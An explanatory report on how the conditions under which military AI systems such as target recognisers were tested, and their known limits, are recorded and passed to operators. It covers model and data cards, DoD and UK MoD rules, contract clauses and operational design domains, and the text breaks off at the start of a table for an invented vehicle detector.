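# Telling operators the conditions under which an AI model was tested

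## What a handover record is and why test results need one

A test result for an AI system holds for the conditions of the test, which include the sensors that supplied the inputs, the weather, the kinds of target, the settings and the people who used the output. A handover record is one or more documents that tell users what those conditions were and where the system is known to fail. The evaluator is whoever tests the system, and may work for the developer, the buyer or an independent test agency. The operator is whoever uses the system's output in the field, such as an image analyst, a weapon crew, a clinician or a police officer. Most of the difficulty arises because evaluators and operators work separately and may never meet.

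In December 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target recognition program that did badly when its test conditions changed. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well under perfect conditions, with data from one sensor that searched for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. When it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from nearly straight above, it was right about 25% of the time, by Simpson's estimate, but reported about 90% confidence. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm, and saw no reason to give up on automatic target recognition.

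This is an official's spoken account, not a published study. Simpson gave no number of images and did not define "right". The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can tell from the account which change caused the failure. Nor does it show how well a recogniser built in 2026 copes with a new viewing angle. Later Air Force exercises tried out AI decision aids, a different kind of system. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported that officials praised the results, though the software still proposed some bad or nonsensical options. Simpson's account does support the modest claim that a system can work in one setting and fail in a similar one without its own confidence score revealing the failure.

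That last part matters most to an operator. Suppose ten alarms appear on a screen, each marked 90%. The operator expects nine of them to be correct. If Simpson's 25% applies to alarms, only two or three are correct. The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) explains the general problem, which is that AI models cannot robustly detect when an input lies outside the range of data they learned from. A model with no training data from below-freezing weather will be inaccurate in such weather, and even an update to a sensor's software can shift the data. So the warning has to come from something other than the confidence score. In Simpson's case, the useful warning would have been one sentence saying that the program had worked only on oblique views of single missiles from one sensor.

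### A performance figure is a conditional claim

Take the figure "recall 90%". Recall is the share of real targets that the system finds. Its companion is precision, the share of the system's alarms that are correct. If $TP$ is the number of real targets that the system reports, $FN$ the number it misses and $FP$ the number of false alarms, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}.$$

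Evaluators prefer this pair to plain accuracy (the share of all outputs that are correct) when targets are rare. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that a model would be 99.99999% accurate but useless if it always predicted that terrorists were not about to attack.

Both formulas count outcomes on a particular set of inputs, and a different set can give different counts. Simpson's recogniser received inputs from a new sensor and a new angle. A change in weather could also alter the counts. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) describes a hypothetical target recogniser that excels in clear weather and fails in fog.

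The counts also depend on the threshold. A detector typically gives each input a score, and the system raises an alarm when the score exceeds the threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more targets but produces more false alarms. The same model can therefore have a recall of 90% or 60%, depending on a setting that someone may change after the test. Training choices also affect the balance between missed targets and false alarms. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a hypothetical chemical agent detector whose developers earn incentives for catching attacks. Training then penalises missed attacks heavily, and false alarms may rise until the detector is unusable on real missions.

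The base rate, which is how common the target is among all the inputs, can also differ between the test and the field. Suppose a recogniser has a recall of 90% and raises a false alarm on 5% of the images that contain no missile. In a test set of 1,000 images, half of them with a missile, it produces 450 correct alarms and 25 false ones, a precision of about 95%. In the field, where perhaps 10 images in 1,000 contain a missile, it produces 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones. Its precision drops to about 15%, though the model and its recall have not changed. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) calls a departure from the training data covariate shift when the inputs look different but the task is the same, and label shift when the same things occur at different rates. An evaluator needs to record enough for a reader to notice either.

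Finally, most of these systems advise a person, and people differ in how they use advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, with members of the general public in a task with a computer decision aid. The cadets accepted incorrect advice, an error known as automation bias, less than half as often as the public did. Both groups more often made the opposite error of discounting correct advice. Operators using a recogniser with 90% recall can therefore act on fewer than 90% of targets, and the size of the shortfall depends on the operator.

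"Recall 90%" means roughly that the system found 90% of the missiles in these images, from this sensor, at these angles and in this weather, at this threshold, with these people confirming the alarms. The purpose of the handover record is to keep those conditions with the 90% figure.

### Where the figures come from

Developers of a machine learning model usually divide their data into three parts. The model learns from the training data, and the developers use the validation data to check progress and adjust the model during training. They keep the test data out of the process until the end, because a model can fit the quirks of examples it has already seen and so look better than it is. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, developers usually hold back 10 to 30 percent of the data for testing. The guidebook also describes independent test sets, which are further portions reserved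 for outside testers. A developer who never sees these sets cannot fit the model to them, even by accident.

An independent test set can reveal that a model has memorised its training data, but not how the model performs in conditions missing from the data altogether. If every image came from one sensor at an oblique angle, a randomly chosen fifth held out for testing will have the same sensor and angle, and the model's score on it will be excellent. The guidebook therefore has testers ask whether the data are correct and sufficient for training a model and, separately, whether they span the intended mission. The second question is about coverage, the share of the expected operating conditions that the test data contain.

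Defence organisations also distinguish developmental tests from operational tests. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies report on the Department of the Air Force (DAF), explains that developmental tests take place during development and check whether a system meets its technical specifications and the contract. Operational tests check whether the system accomplishes the mission when representative personnel use it in conditions as close as possible to combat. Aircraft have traditionally gone through the two kinds of test in separate phases. The National Academies committee thought this separation fails for AI because developers keep retraining models as conditions change. It also considered it certain that fielded models will encounter conditions absent from their training data. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) now sets the procedures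 for operational tests of AI-enabled systems. The distinction helps readers of a handover record interpret test results, because a recall figure from a developmental test may describe the model alone on stored images, with no operator involved.

### Model cards and data cards

The best-known format for passing on test conditions is the model card, a document that describes a model's intended use, its test results by condition and its limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers release a one- or two-page card with each trained model. They were responding to errors found only after models were in use, such as commercial face recognition systems failing to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab. They borrowed the idea partly from electronics, where manufacturers supply datasheets on how a component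 performs under different test conditions.

A card in Mitchell and colleagues' format names the developer and version, the intended uses and users, out-of-scope uses, the metrics and thresholds, and the data behind the results. Above all, they ask developers to break down the results by whatever could plausibly change them, which for them meant groups of people, the instruments that capture the input (such as a camera's lens), and the environment (such as lighting and humidity). They also ask for results on combinations of these factors, because a model may work under each of two conditions but fail when they occur together.

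An overall test result can hide poor performance in some conditions. Suppose that 90% of the missiles in a test set appear in clear weather, where the system finds 95% of them, and the other 10% appear in haze, where it finds 45%. Overall recall is $0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 45\% = 90\%$. That figure is correct, but it is no use to a unit stationed somewhere hazy, where the system will find fewer than half of the missiles.

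Developers also use the card to list the factors that could foreseeably affect performance and the factors they actually report on, and to explain why the two lists differ. For a smile detector, Mitchell and colleagues listed race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as potentially relevant. Their public set of celebrity photographs let them break results down only by age and gender, and the card states this. The factors missing from the second list are known limits, a term that covers both conditions where performance falls and conditions where nobody has measured it. For Simpson's recogniser, the first list would include sensor, viewing angle and number of missiles, and an honest second list would have shown how little of this anyone had tested.

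Mitchell and colleagues themselves warned that a model card is only as useful and accurate as its writer's integrity allows. They doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones, and they wanted other checks too, including third-party audits. A developer's card is better read as a set of claims for the evaluator to test. The card is also designed to describe a model, but an operator uses a system that combines the model with a sensor, a threshold, a screen and a procedure. A handover record can include the model card, but it also needs the evaluator's own results.

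A data card is a document that accompanies a dataset. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, it should cover where the data came from, when and why they were collected, what the labels mean, how the developers transformed or artificially extended the data, and any known limitations. An evaluator can use it to spot conditions missing from the dataset before running any tests.

### What gets lost between developer and operator

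The record has to travel from developer to evaluator to buyer to commander to operator. (The real order is messier, since the buyer usually signs a contract before anyone tests anything.)

The developer starts out knowing the most, including which images the team threw away and which labels were doubtful. Much of this can fail to reach the evaluator because nobody bought the rights to it. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that traditional data rights might not give the government access to the training and test data or to key features of the model. In some cases government testers cannot even query the model separately and have to infer its weaknesses from the behaviour of the whole system. Such an evaluator can report that the system did badly at night, but not whether the training data had few night images or none. SERC's *Enhancing Testing Evaluation of AI Enabled DoD Systems using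 MBSE* (2024), a set of slides on a process that a team at the non-profit MITRE developed for the Pentagon, therefore pairs evaluation, data and model cards with defined rights to the data and the model. Those rights have to be defined before the contract is signed, because the evaluator has little to bargain with afterwards.

The evaluator learns where the system failed and what went untested. On any serious programme the list of untested conditions is long, because the data needed can exceed what anyone could feasibly collect. The buyer mostly wants to know whether the system met its specification. If the specification reads "recall of at least 90%", the answer is yes or no, and the breakdown by weather can be left out at this point without anyone deciding to hide it. The specification may also have set the wrong requirement. The guidebook says a common failure is to set model specifications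 or contractor incentives in ways that do not support the mission.

A commander decides where and when to use the system, and so needs to know its limits more than its average performance. But the commander may be told little more than that the system passed its tests. The operator then has only a box on a screen and a score. If the commander has moved the system to a different aircraft with a different camera, the operator may have no way of knowing that the change matters. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a Pentagon checklist for responsible AI (RAI), has staff ask whether the data, model and system cards are up to date, and whether people in various roles and at various technical levels can access and understand them. Those are the right questions, but people may still not read a card that is current, accessible and clear.

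### Documents that do a different job

A specification sets out what the buyer wants. It may include an operational design domain, which lists the conditions in which the system is designed to work. But if a specification says the system "shall detect missiles in all weather", only testing in all weather can show whether it does. A reader who mistakes the design conditions for the tested ones will trust the system too much.

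A marketing sheet can be harder to tell apart from a handover record, because its number may come from a real test. But the seller chose which number to print and has good reason not to mention the haze.

A user manual explains how to operate the system, such as how to move the threshold. The handover record adds how missed targets and false alarms changed when the evaluator moved it. The two don't need to be separate documents, and for a weapon crew the manual may well be the best place for the record.

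A handover record is more closely related to a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) applies this claims-based approach to defence AI, and notes that testers may be unable to test all foreseeable uses and conditions. Suppose someone claims that a recogniser will rarely mistake a civilian lorry for a missile launcher, which depends on the false alarm rate for lorries. If the test images contained no lorries, the claim lacks the evidence it needs, and an assessor could find this out from the handover record. The record itself makes no argument, so "Right about 25% of the time from near vertical, with reported confidence of about 90%" would be a perfectly good entry, even though it is a strong reason not to field the system for that use.

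## What defence rules and contracts require evaluators to hand over

American defence evaluators have to write down most of what a handover record needs, but the main rules do not clearly oblige anyone to give it to the operator. Those rules are in DoD Manual 5000.101, which the Department of Defense issued on 9 December 2024. The manual binds the military services and covers both operational tests and live fire tests. Live fire tests examine whether a system survives attack and whether its weapons have the intended effect. British policy includes a duty to inform operators, but it is narrower than it first appears.

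The manual still seems to be in force. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, shows no amendments to it, and the list's latest entry dates from July 2026. (Department of War is the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense.) The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* runs to April 2026 and shows no replacement for the instruction that the manual falls under.

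### What evaluators have to write down

Every programme needs a test strategy, in which the programme manager and the testers agree on what they will test, how, and with what resources. When the system includes AI, paragraph 4.1.a of the manual requires the strategy to contain data cards, and model cards that inform "stakeholders" of the model's capabilities, limitations and performance figures. The strategy must also explain how the testers will build and maintain their test sets, which metrics they will use, and which results they will need to check again if, for example, the system gets a new sensor or data feed.

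Planning begins when the programme begins, so a card in the strategy describes the model before its operational test. The cards can be updated when the testers revise the strategy as the system matures, but the manual does not require anyone to add the operational results. It also does not say who should write the cards. Paragraph 3.8.c requires the programme manager to plan for documents such as model and data cards "as necessary". A manager short of time could use that phrase to justify leaving the cards out, although paragraph 4.1.a makes no such exception.

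Paragraph 4.1.b of the manual requires testers to describe, in the plan for each test, how the training and validation data relate to the test data. The description could include, for example, differences in where the data came from and how well the data cover the expected operational conditions. The plan must also separate real data from synthetic data, state when and how often the developers retrain the model, and address conditions that could push the system outside its expected bounds.

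Consider what this would have meant for the target recogniser that Maj. Gen. Simpson described. A plan that followed paragraph 4.1.b would have shown that the training images came from one sensor at an oblique angle and that the new images came from another sensor, nearly overhead. Anyone who read the plan would have seen the problem before there was a score to argue about. But coverage is only an example in brackets, and the paragraph sets no minimum. A plan with one vague sentence about coverage might well pass. (The manual has separate provisions on measuring whether a test was adequate.)

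The manual also distinguishes the ordinary test set, which developers and testers share, from an independent set that only the testers hold. The independent set must include both familiar and unfamiliar inputs so that testers can see how the system performs when conditions change. A "trusted agent" appointed by the programme manager helps the testers choose and reserve these data. A recall of 90% on the shared set is a much weaker claim than 90% on the independent set, so the record should show which set produced the figure.

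### Testing the instructions and the people who read them

Paragraph 3.3.a is the most interesting part of the manual for an operator, because it requires evaluators to assess how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope (the range of conditions in which its makers expect it to perform acceptably). Evaluators also assess whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, and whether their instructions and other resources are good enough.

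If a recogniser does badly in haze, an evaluator could give crews the draft instructions, show them hazy images and ask how far they trust the alarms. If the crews trust them as much as before, that is a finding about the system, even if the model performs as its specification predicts. A developmental test on stored images would not produce this finding.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which governs operational tests of all kinds of systems, supports this approach. For software, the system under test includes the manuals, training and helpdesk. Trained operators must run the system, and the contractor's staff may take part only in roles they would have in real operations, so an engineer who knows about the haze can't stand behind the crew and warn them.

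Paragraph 3.3.a is weak because it requires only evaluation. It does not require anyone to add the limits that the test revealed to the instructions. A conscientious programme manager would add them anyway, but an evaluator can comply fully by reporting that the instructions are poor, and that report may go to people who have never met the crew.

### Who receives each document

For test reports, the manual refers evaluators to Instruction 5000.98. The instruction requires reports to give the test conditions, the limitations of the test, the data and the evaluation, with recommendations that support both the acquisition decision and "user needs". For AI-enabled systems, the instruction mistakenly refers readers to a manual numbered 5000.97, which is not on the department's list of manuals. Presumably someone renumbered the AI manual late in the process.

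It also lists recipients, but not the unit that uses the system. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who appears throughout the table, is the Pentagon official who oversees testing of major or otherwise important programmes.

| Document | What it tells the reader | Recipients or approvers under the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test strategy, with model and data cards | What the model is for, its limits and metrics, and how testers will examine it | The programme manager and the test team, which includes representatives of users; the Director, for programmes under oversight |
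| Test plan | How the training, validation and test data relate, and which conditions the test includes | The Director, for programmes under oversight |
| Operational test report | Test conditions, limitations, results and recommendations | The head of the military service and the programme manager; the Director, for programmes under oversight |
| The Director's own report | Whether the test was adequate and the system effective | The Secretary of Defense's office, the official who approves the programme, the Joint Staff, the services, Congress's defence committees and "other key stakeholders" |

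The user representatives on the test team are the best link to operators in the field. They see the strategy while it is being developed and can object if a card is unreadable. But they are a few people chosen during development, and the crew who receive the system three years later may never have heard of them.

This arrangement has a reasonable defence. Armed forces are hierarchies, so the head of a service who receives a report has the authority to inform every unit below. A rule that listed each squadron would be impractical. Test reports can also be classified, so operators may not be allowed to read the reports on their own equipment.

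Neither point shows that the information reaches operators. The head of a service receives the report to make decisions about buying and fielding. The reporting clauses don't require anyone to then extract the limits and send them on. Classification is a reason to write a short extract that operators are allowed to read, but the clauses don't mention one.

A unit could ask for the test data. The instruction requires programme managers to keep it in a shared store, with descriptions of the test environments and conditions, notes of departures from the test plan, plain-English definitions of each data field and a named contact. People with security clearance and a "need to know" can have access. The store would be very useful to whoever writes a handover record, but almost useless to a weapon crew, who would have to learn that it exists, get permission and then analyse a dataset.

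The gap matters most for systems that are fielded early. The instruction's route for urgent needs is meant for equipment that the services can field in under two years, and its test strategy must include a plan for an assessment after deployment. Units may therefore be using a system before evaluators have finished assessing it. When evaluators assess a system for early fielding, they judge it for one theatre and one "tailored use". If the system then moves to another theatre, its new users most need to know which theatre it was assessed for, but nobody has a clear duty to tell them.

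### Systems that the manual does not cover

The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns a sequence of choices by pursuing a reward, or to generative AI, which includes language models. The Department of Defense promised to update it when test procedures for these "advanced types of AI" mature. The manual's main subject is supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as an image recogniser does. (Oddly, it gives hallucinations as an example of what might take a system outside its bounds. That must be a trace of an earlier and wider scope, or of somebody's worry about the future.)

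This exclusion was already large in 2024 and is larger now. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from GAO, the congressional watchdog, says the department counted 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. GAO examined some of these, including target recognition, which the manual covers, and agentic AI, in which a system plans and carries out tasks. Most agentic systems now run on language models, so the manual's requirements for cards and coverage would not apply to them. Instruction 5000.98 applies whatever the technology, so a programme that buys a language model through the ordinary acquisition system still needs a test report that states conditions and limitations.

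Separate rules cover purchases of language models. The White House's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires federal agencies to put certain terms into new contracts for these models. The memo is meant to enforce President Trump's order that such models be truthful and ideologically neutral. It has little to do with test conditions, but it calls for some of the same documents. ExecutiveGov reported that agencies should ask vendors for model, system or data cards, resources for end users, an acceptable use policy and a way for users to send feedback. They may also ask for results of model evaluations.

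The Pentagon followed on 20 October 2026 with its own memo. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that the memo supplies templates, including contract wording and instructions to vendors on which documents to provide. Pentagon buyers can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase. A buyer acquiring a language model could extend them to request the conditions under which it was tested.

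The White House memo, however, excludes national security systems that the Department of Defense manages, according to *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. A language model that helps analysts sort intelligence could easily be part of such a system. That model would fall outside both the manual and the White House memo, and its users would depend on the general instruction and whatever the buyer thought to put in the contract.

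### The guidebook and the test frameworks

Two further American sources are guidance, which a programme can depart from. The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental tests, from February 2025, describes model cards more usefully than the manual does. The card should identify the model, explain its purpose and list its known faults. A data card should let testers trace a feature of the training data to the model's outputs. If a recogniser fails on overhead views, for instance, the data card should show testers that the training data contained none.

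The guidebook also connects documents to use. One of the department's ethical principles is that relevant personnel must have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and the guidebook's authors point out that what counts as appropriate varies with the way a unit employs the system. An analyst who checks every alarm against the original image can manage with less than a crew that has ten seconds to respond. (The example is hypothetical, but it's the kind of difference that a single card for all users would miss.)

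The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which coordinates AI work across the department, has a set of test strategy frameworks with four focus areas. According to the framework on operational tests, which the guidebook quotes, these tests cannot cover the whole range of conditions because time, money, expertise and infrastructure are limited. It can also be "difficult, if not impossible" to work out which conditions are likely to cause failures.

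If that is right, every honest record will list untested conditions, and readers should worry about a record that doesn't. The guidebook says testers can still choose sensibly what to test. It suggests finding the parts of the design that matter most to the mission and that field conditions are most likely to strain, and testing those early and heavily. It also warns that improving a model's average performance can make its worst performance worse. For example, retraining a recogniser might raise its overall recall from 90% to 92% but lower its recall in haze. A card with only the average would report this as an improvement.

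### The British duty to tell operators

The British counterpart to these documents is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936 (JSP stands for Joint Service Publication). It covers more than the American manual. Its examples include reinforcement learning in command systems and language models in human resources, but it excludes common office tools when the risk is low. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for good practice.

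Paragraph 75 requires staff to define the operating context of the AI and communicate it to "relevant stakeholders such as risk-owners and operators", a duty that the American manual lacks. A risk owner is the person who answers for the risk of using the system. Paragraph 177 requires a clear definition of the approved operational design domain, which it defines as the environment in which the AI has demonstrated acceptable performance. The approved domain therefore includes only conditions supported by testing, unlike the usual list of conditions for which a system was designed.

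The policy is less firm about failures. Models for real-world use must come with information that permits "risk informed use", but this information only "should" include known errors and weaknesses. When designers cannot remove a failure mode, they must report the remaining risk to the risk owner, but the paragraph doesn't mention operators. Read strictly, then, the policy guarantees that operators learn where the system works but not how it fails. The passages on training would help close this gap, since they treat an understanding of the system's limitations as essential for its users and for those who decide when to employ it. But the policy also uses "should" rather than "must" for considering that understanding when planning the training.

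The rules on verification are stricter. Testers must test the AI across its whole operational design domain, including the boundaries and realistic rare cases, and show that it behaves safely when inputs fall outside that domain. After an update, they must test old behaviours as well as new ones. If the test environment differs from the final system, someone must analyse the difference and deal with it. The policy explicitly applies this to AI that moves from one operational system to another with different inputs. Simpson's recogniser was in almost exactly this situation when it received data from a new sensor.

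Each major part of the ministry must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. When AI passes from development to operational use, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk of using it. The American manual has no equivalent. An officer who must accept a risk by name has a personal reason to ask what the tests left out, so this requirement may improve the test record more than requiring another document would.

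JSP 936 sets out what the ministry thinks operators ought to receive, but it is weak evidence of what they do receive. The cover note describes the policy as, in many ways, an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. The ministry has made several pieces of preliminary guidance available internally, including a template model card. It expects teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

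### Writing the record into the contract

None of these rules can secure information that the supplier has no obligation to provide. Under paragraph 4.1.c of the Department of Defense manual, testers need the developer's computing environment, the training and validation data, the models with their trained parameters, and the training methods, in enough detail to check the developer's own performance results. But the paragraph only has testers "inform" the contract, which means advising on it. Elsewhere the manual makes the programme manager responsible for ensuring that testers have access to training data and technical specifications, so the manager has to get that access written into the contract before signing.

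Requirements need to be written as carefully as the terms of access. The Department of Defense guidebook gives "detects targets as well as humans" as an example of a requirement that is hard to test, because it could refer to the best human or the average one, and to peak or typical performance. A supplier can meet one version of it and hand over a result that is no use to an operator. If the requirement is instead "finds at least 85% of launchers in haze, from sensor B, at angles between 60 and 90 degrees", operators will be able to use the test result in the field whether the system passes or fails.

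The guidebook also recommends paying for diagnostic instruments, meaning software that records how the model reached its outputs. To apply a test result to new conditions, an evaluator has to know whether the model was right for the right reasons. A recogniser that has learned to look for the concrete pads launchers usually stand on will not cope with a new background, yet it can have the same score as one that finds launchers by their shape, which may cope. Such instruments add weight and use space and power in the fielded system, so the buyer has to ask for them before the design is settled.

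Clauses like the following would secure most of the information needed for a handover record. The details suit a target recogniser, and a contracts lawyer would have to adapt them.

1. The supplier shall give government testers the training and validation data, the trained model and the training settings, in enough detail for them to check the supplier's performance figures.
2. The supplier shall deliver a model card and a data card with each version, at least 30 days before the government tests it. The cards shall give separate results for each sensor, viewing angle and weather condition in the specification, and shall list the conditions for which the supplier has no data.
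3. The government will test each version on data that the supplier has not seen. It will tell the supplier which conditions the data cover and how it will calculate the results, but will not release the data.
4. Government testers may run the model separately from the rest of the system and record its score for every input.
5. The supplier shall notify the government before it changes the model, the training data, the threshold or any software that prepares the inputs, and shall repeat the agreed tests. No change takes effect in the field until the government accepts it.
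6. If the system contains another company's model or data, the supplier shall obtain the same information from that company or state on the card what is missing.
7. The government may give the cards and all test results to any unit that operates or maintains the system.

The last clause matters because a supplier that marks its model card as proprietary could restrict who may read it, which would prevent the buyer from freely sharing the model's known limits with the crew. The clause on changes is needed because a supplier can otherwise update the model and leave the record describing the old version. Under UK Ministry of Defence policy, which covers similar ground more loosely, contracts should consider access to data, algorithms and models throughout the system's life, and should settle who owns them and the tests. They should also address the need for stakeholders to understand the AI.

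### What suppliers object to

Suppliers may object that disclosure would expose their trade secrets. A supplier's advantage may lie in its training data, its method for generating synthetic data or the settings it found through long trial and error, and a competitor might see these once they are in a government office. The guidebook takes this concern seriously and expects synthetic data to be especially sensitive. The White House memo favours suppliers more strongly where language models are concerned. According to ExecutiveGov, it advises agencies not to force vendors to divulge model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. These are the "trained parameters" that the manual has testers try to obtain. The two documents do not formally contradict each other, because the manual excludes language models, but a supplier of either kind of system can be expected to quote the more favourable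 text.

Ownership and access are separate questions, and a contract that treats them separately can resolve some of the dispute. In comments on a draft clause from the General Services Administration, a large federal buyer, the trade association ACT (2026) welcomed a clarification that companies keep the intellectual property in training data and weights they developed independently of government contracts. Testers don't need to own any of this material. They could, for example, inspect the data on the supplier's premises under an agreement not to remove anything.

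ACT's stronger complaint was that the government could terminate contracts arbitrarily by judging models against vague principles. EPIC, a privacy group whose priorities usually differ from industry's, and its coalition partners similarly objected that the draft would let the government use its own benchmarks to test models for compliance with undefined requirements. Both were objecting to ideological neutrality as a standard, but their criticism also applies to withheld test data. A supplier can fairly refuse to have its contract depend on a secret test of an unstated requirement. The third clause above therefore discloses the conditions and the method of calculation and keeps only the images secret.

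Cost is a harder objection to answer. Breaking down results by condition takes more data and staff time, and repeating tests after each change delays updates that may be improvements. The guidebook suggests inviting bids with different levels of data sharing, so that the buyer can see how much access adds to the price. Suppose a supplier offers a recogniser for $10 million with its training data closed, or for $12 million with access. If the testers estimate that they would need an extra $3 million of test sorties to find the weak spots without the data, the open bid is $1 million cheaper overall. If they would need only $500,000 of extra sorties, the open bid costs $1.5 million more, and the buyer has to decide whether better knowledge of the recogniser's limits is worth that.

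Finally, a supplier may not have the information, because many companies build on models that someone else trained. As Harper reported, an attachment to the Pentagon's October memo acknowledges that more information is generally available from sources closer to the original developer of a language model. A reseller cannot write a data card for data it has never seen, and if the contract requires one, the buyer will get a made-up card. A card that reads "training data unknown" is better, since the evaluator then knows to rely on independent tests. A buyer with little bargaining power should give up other demands before those tests, because they reveal none of the supplier's secrets and measure performance in the conditions the buyer chose.

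## Describing the operating conditions and measuring how much of them was tested

Before buyers can test an AI system in conditions they choose, someone has to write those conditions down, usually as an operational design domain. The term comes from self-driving cars, where a domain might consist of motorways in daylight and dry weather. Once the domain is written down, evaluators can calculate how much of it the test data cover.

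### Writing the domain

A description of the operating conditions starts with a list of the factors that could change how well the system performs. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts these factors into three groups. Environmental factors are conditions outside the system, such as temperature, dust or, for a camera, brightness and blur. Operational factors describe what the aircraft is doing, such as its altitude and speed. System health factors cover wear and faults, including whether the system should still work after a sensor fails. System health is probably the easiest group to forget, because people tend to imagine the equipment as new.

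Each factor then needs a range or list of values and, where it matters, a note of how often each value occurs. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a software component for take-off. Its domain runs from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 (40% of the speed of sound) and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The developers have too little data on take-offs below sea level, so they restrict the component's model to altitudes of zero and above. A pilot who read only the component's domain would not know that something other than the model has to handle take-offs below sea level, such as from an airfield beside the Dead Sea.

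The writer also has to state which combinations to exclude. Mach 0 and 15,000 feet are each within range, but an aircraft can't be at both because no runway is that high. The writer should give the reason for each exclusion, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether the combination never occurs or there was no data for it.

The take-off example also shows how a domain can be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the operators would discover in service that the range was too narrow. That error is fairly easy to spot because the speed is out of range. Leaving out a factor, such as air temperature, is worse. The model can then receive an ordinary speed and altitude and still respond wrongly, because the air is warmer than when the developers collected their data. Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring software may be unable to detect such inputs, as every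 value it checks is within its range.

*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues, 2024) applies the process to a system that watches for intruding drones with a radar and a camera. The team began with scenarios from experts. In one, a drone half a metre wide, 450 metres away, approaches from the left at 1 metre per second on a clear winter afternoon, with the sun in view and low buildings behind. The team then turned the scenarios into limits: drones with two or four rotors, measuring 0.5 to 1 metre; urban, suburban or rural areas; times between 6 am and 10 pm; and light ranging from sunny to slightly cloudy.

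However, a camera model receives only pixels, not the information that a drone is 450 metres away. Belcaid and colleagues therefore wrote another domain for the images, with limits on brightness and on the size in pixels and position of objects. In this domain, drones were equally likely to appear anywhere in the image, but 70% of the objects in the team's data were in a narrow area at the centre. A model trained on those images could learn to detect drones mainly in the centre and miss one entering from the side, when a guard most needs the warning.

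Distant aeroplanes and helicopters can look like drones, so the team treated them as outliers. It noted that a ban on installing the system near airports would make these outliers as rare as necessary. The ban only works if the people who install the system know about it, and a unit that doesn't know might well choose to protect an airfield first.

Users should review the domain because they notice different problems from developers. For example, the published limits are 6 am to 10 pm and "sunny" to "slightly cloudy". It is dark at 10 pm in a European winter, so a guard would immediately ask whether the system works at night. A developer may know the answer so well that they never think of the question. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), which deals with farm machinery, describes a systematic review in which reviewers compare the draft domain with concrete scenarios,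 look for gaps and for cases the machine cannot handle, revise the draft, and repeat with more scenarios. A drone crew could use its last twenty missions as scenarios.

### What the standards add

Road-vehicle standards are the most developed. ISO 34503, an international standard, provides a common vocabulary for roads, surroundings and weather. It grades rain in millimetres per hour, which a tester and a driver can both measure even if they disagree about what counts as "light rain". *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) uses this vocabulary to write domains that software can check, and distinguishes restrictive definitions from permissive ones. A restrictive definition includes only the conditions it lists, while a permissive one includes everything it doesn't exclude. A handover record should use restrictive definitions, because a permissive one would include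 any condition the writer forgot to exclude, such as hail.

*VeriODD* (2025) describes a tool that translates a written domain into logical formulas. A solver checks whether the domain contradicts itself and whether a given set of conditions falls within it. Such a tool might help with a domain of several hundred lines, but it can't find a factor the writer left out. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation.

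The main aviation standard for equipment that uses machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, is behind schedule. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for the aerospace industry, are preparing it jointly, and Kaakai and colleagues wrote their paper as a basis for it. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. *WG-114*, the web page of the responsible EUROCAE working group, has since listed the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

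The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set its own objectives. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), they require developers to show that their data are complete, meaning that they span the combinations of conditions in the domain, and representative, meaning that conditions occur in the data as often as the domain prescribes. The paper finds no comprehensive process in the literature that achieves both. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) criticises EASA for relying on these domains without giving developers further guidance on how to define them. Defence evaluators can borrow a good deal from the aviation and automotive industries, but they will need to add conditions that road standards don't cover, such as camouflage and decoys.

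### An invented vehicle detector

In an invented example, an AI system finds military vehicles in images from a drone. Its developers and a few drone crews agree on five factors to describe its operating conditions.

| Factor | Values |
| --- | --- |
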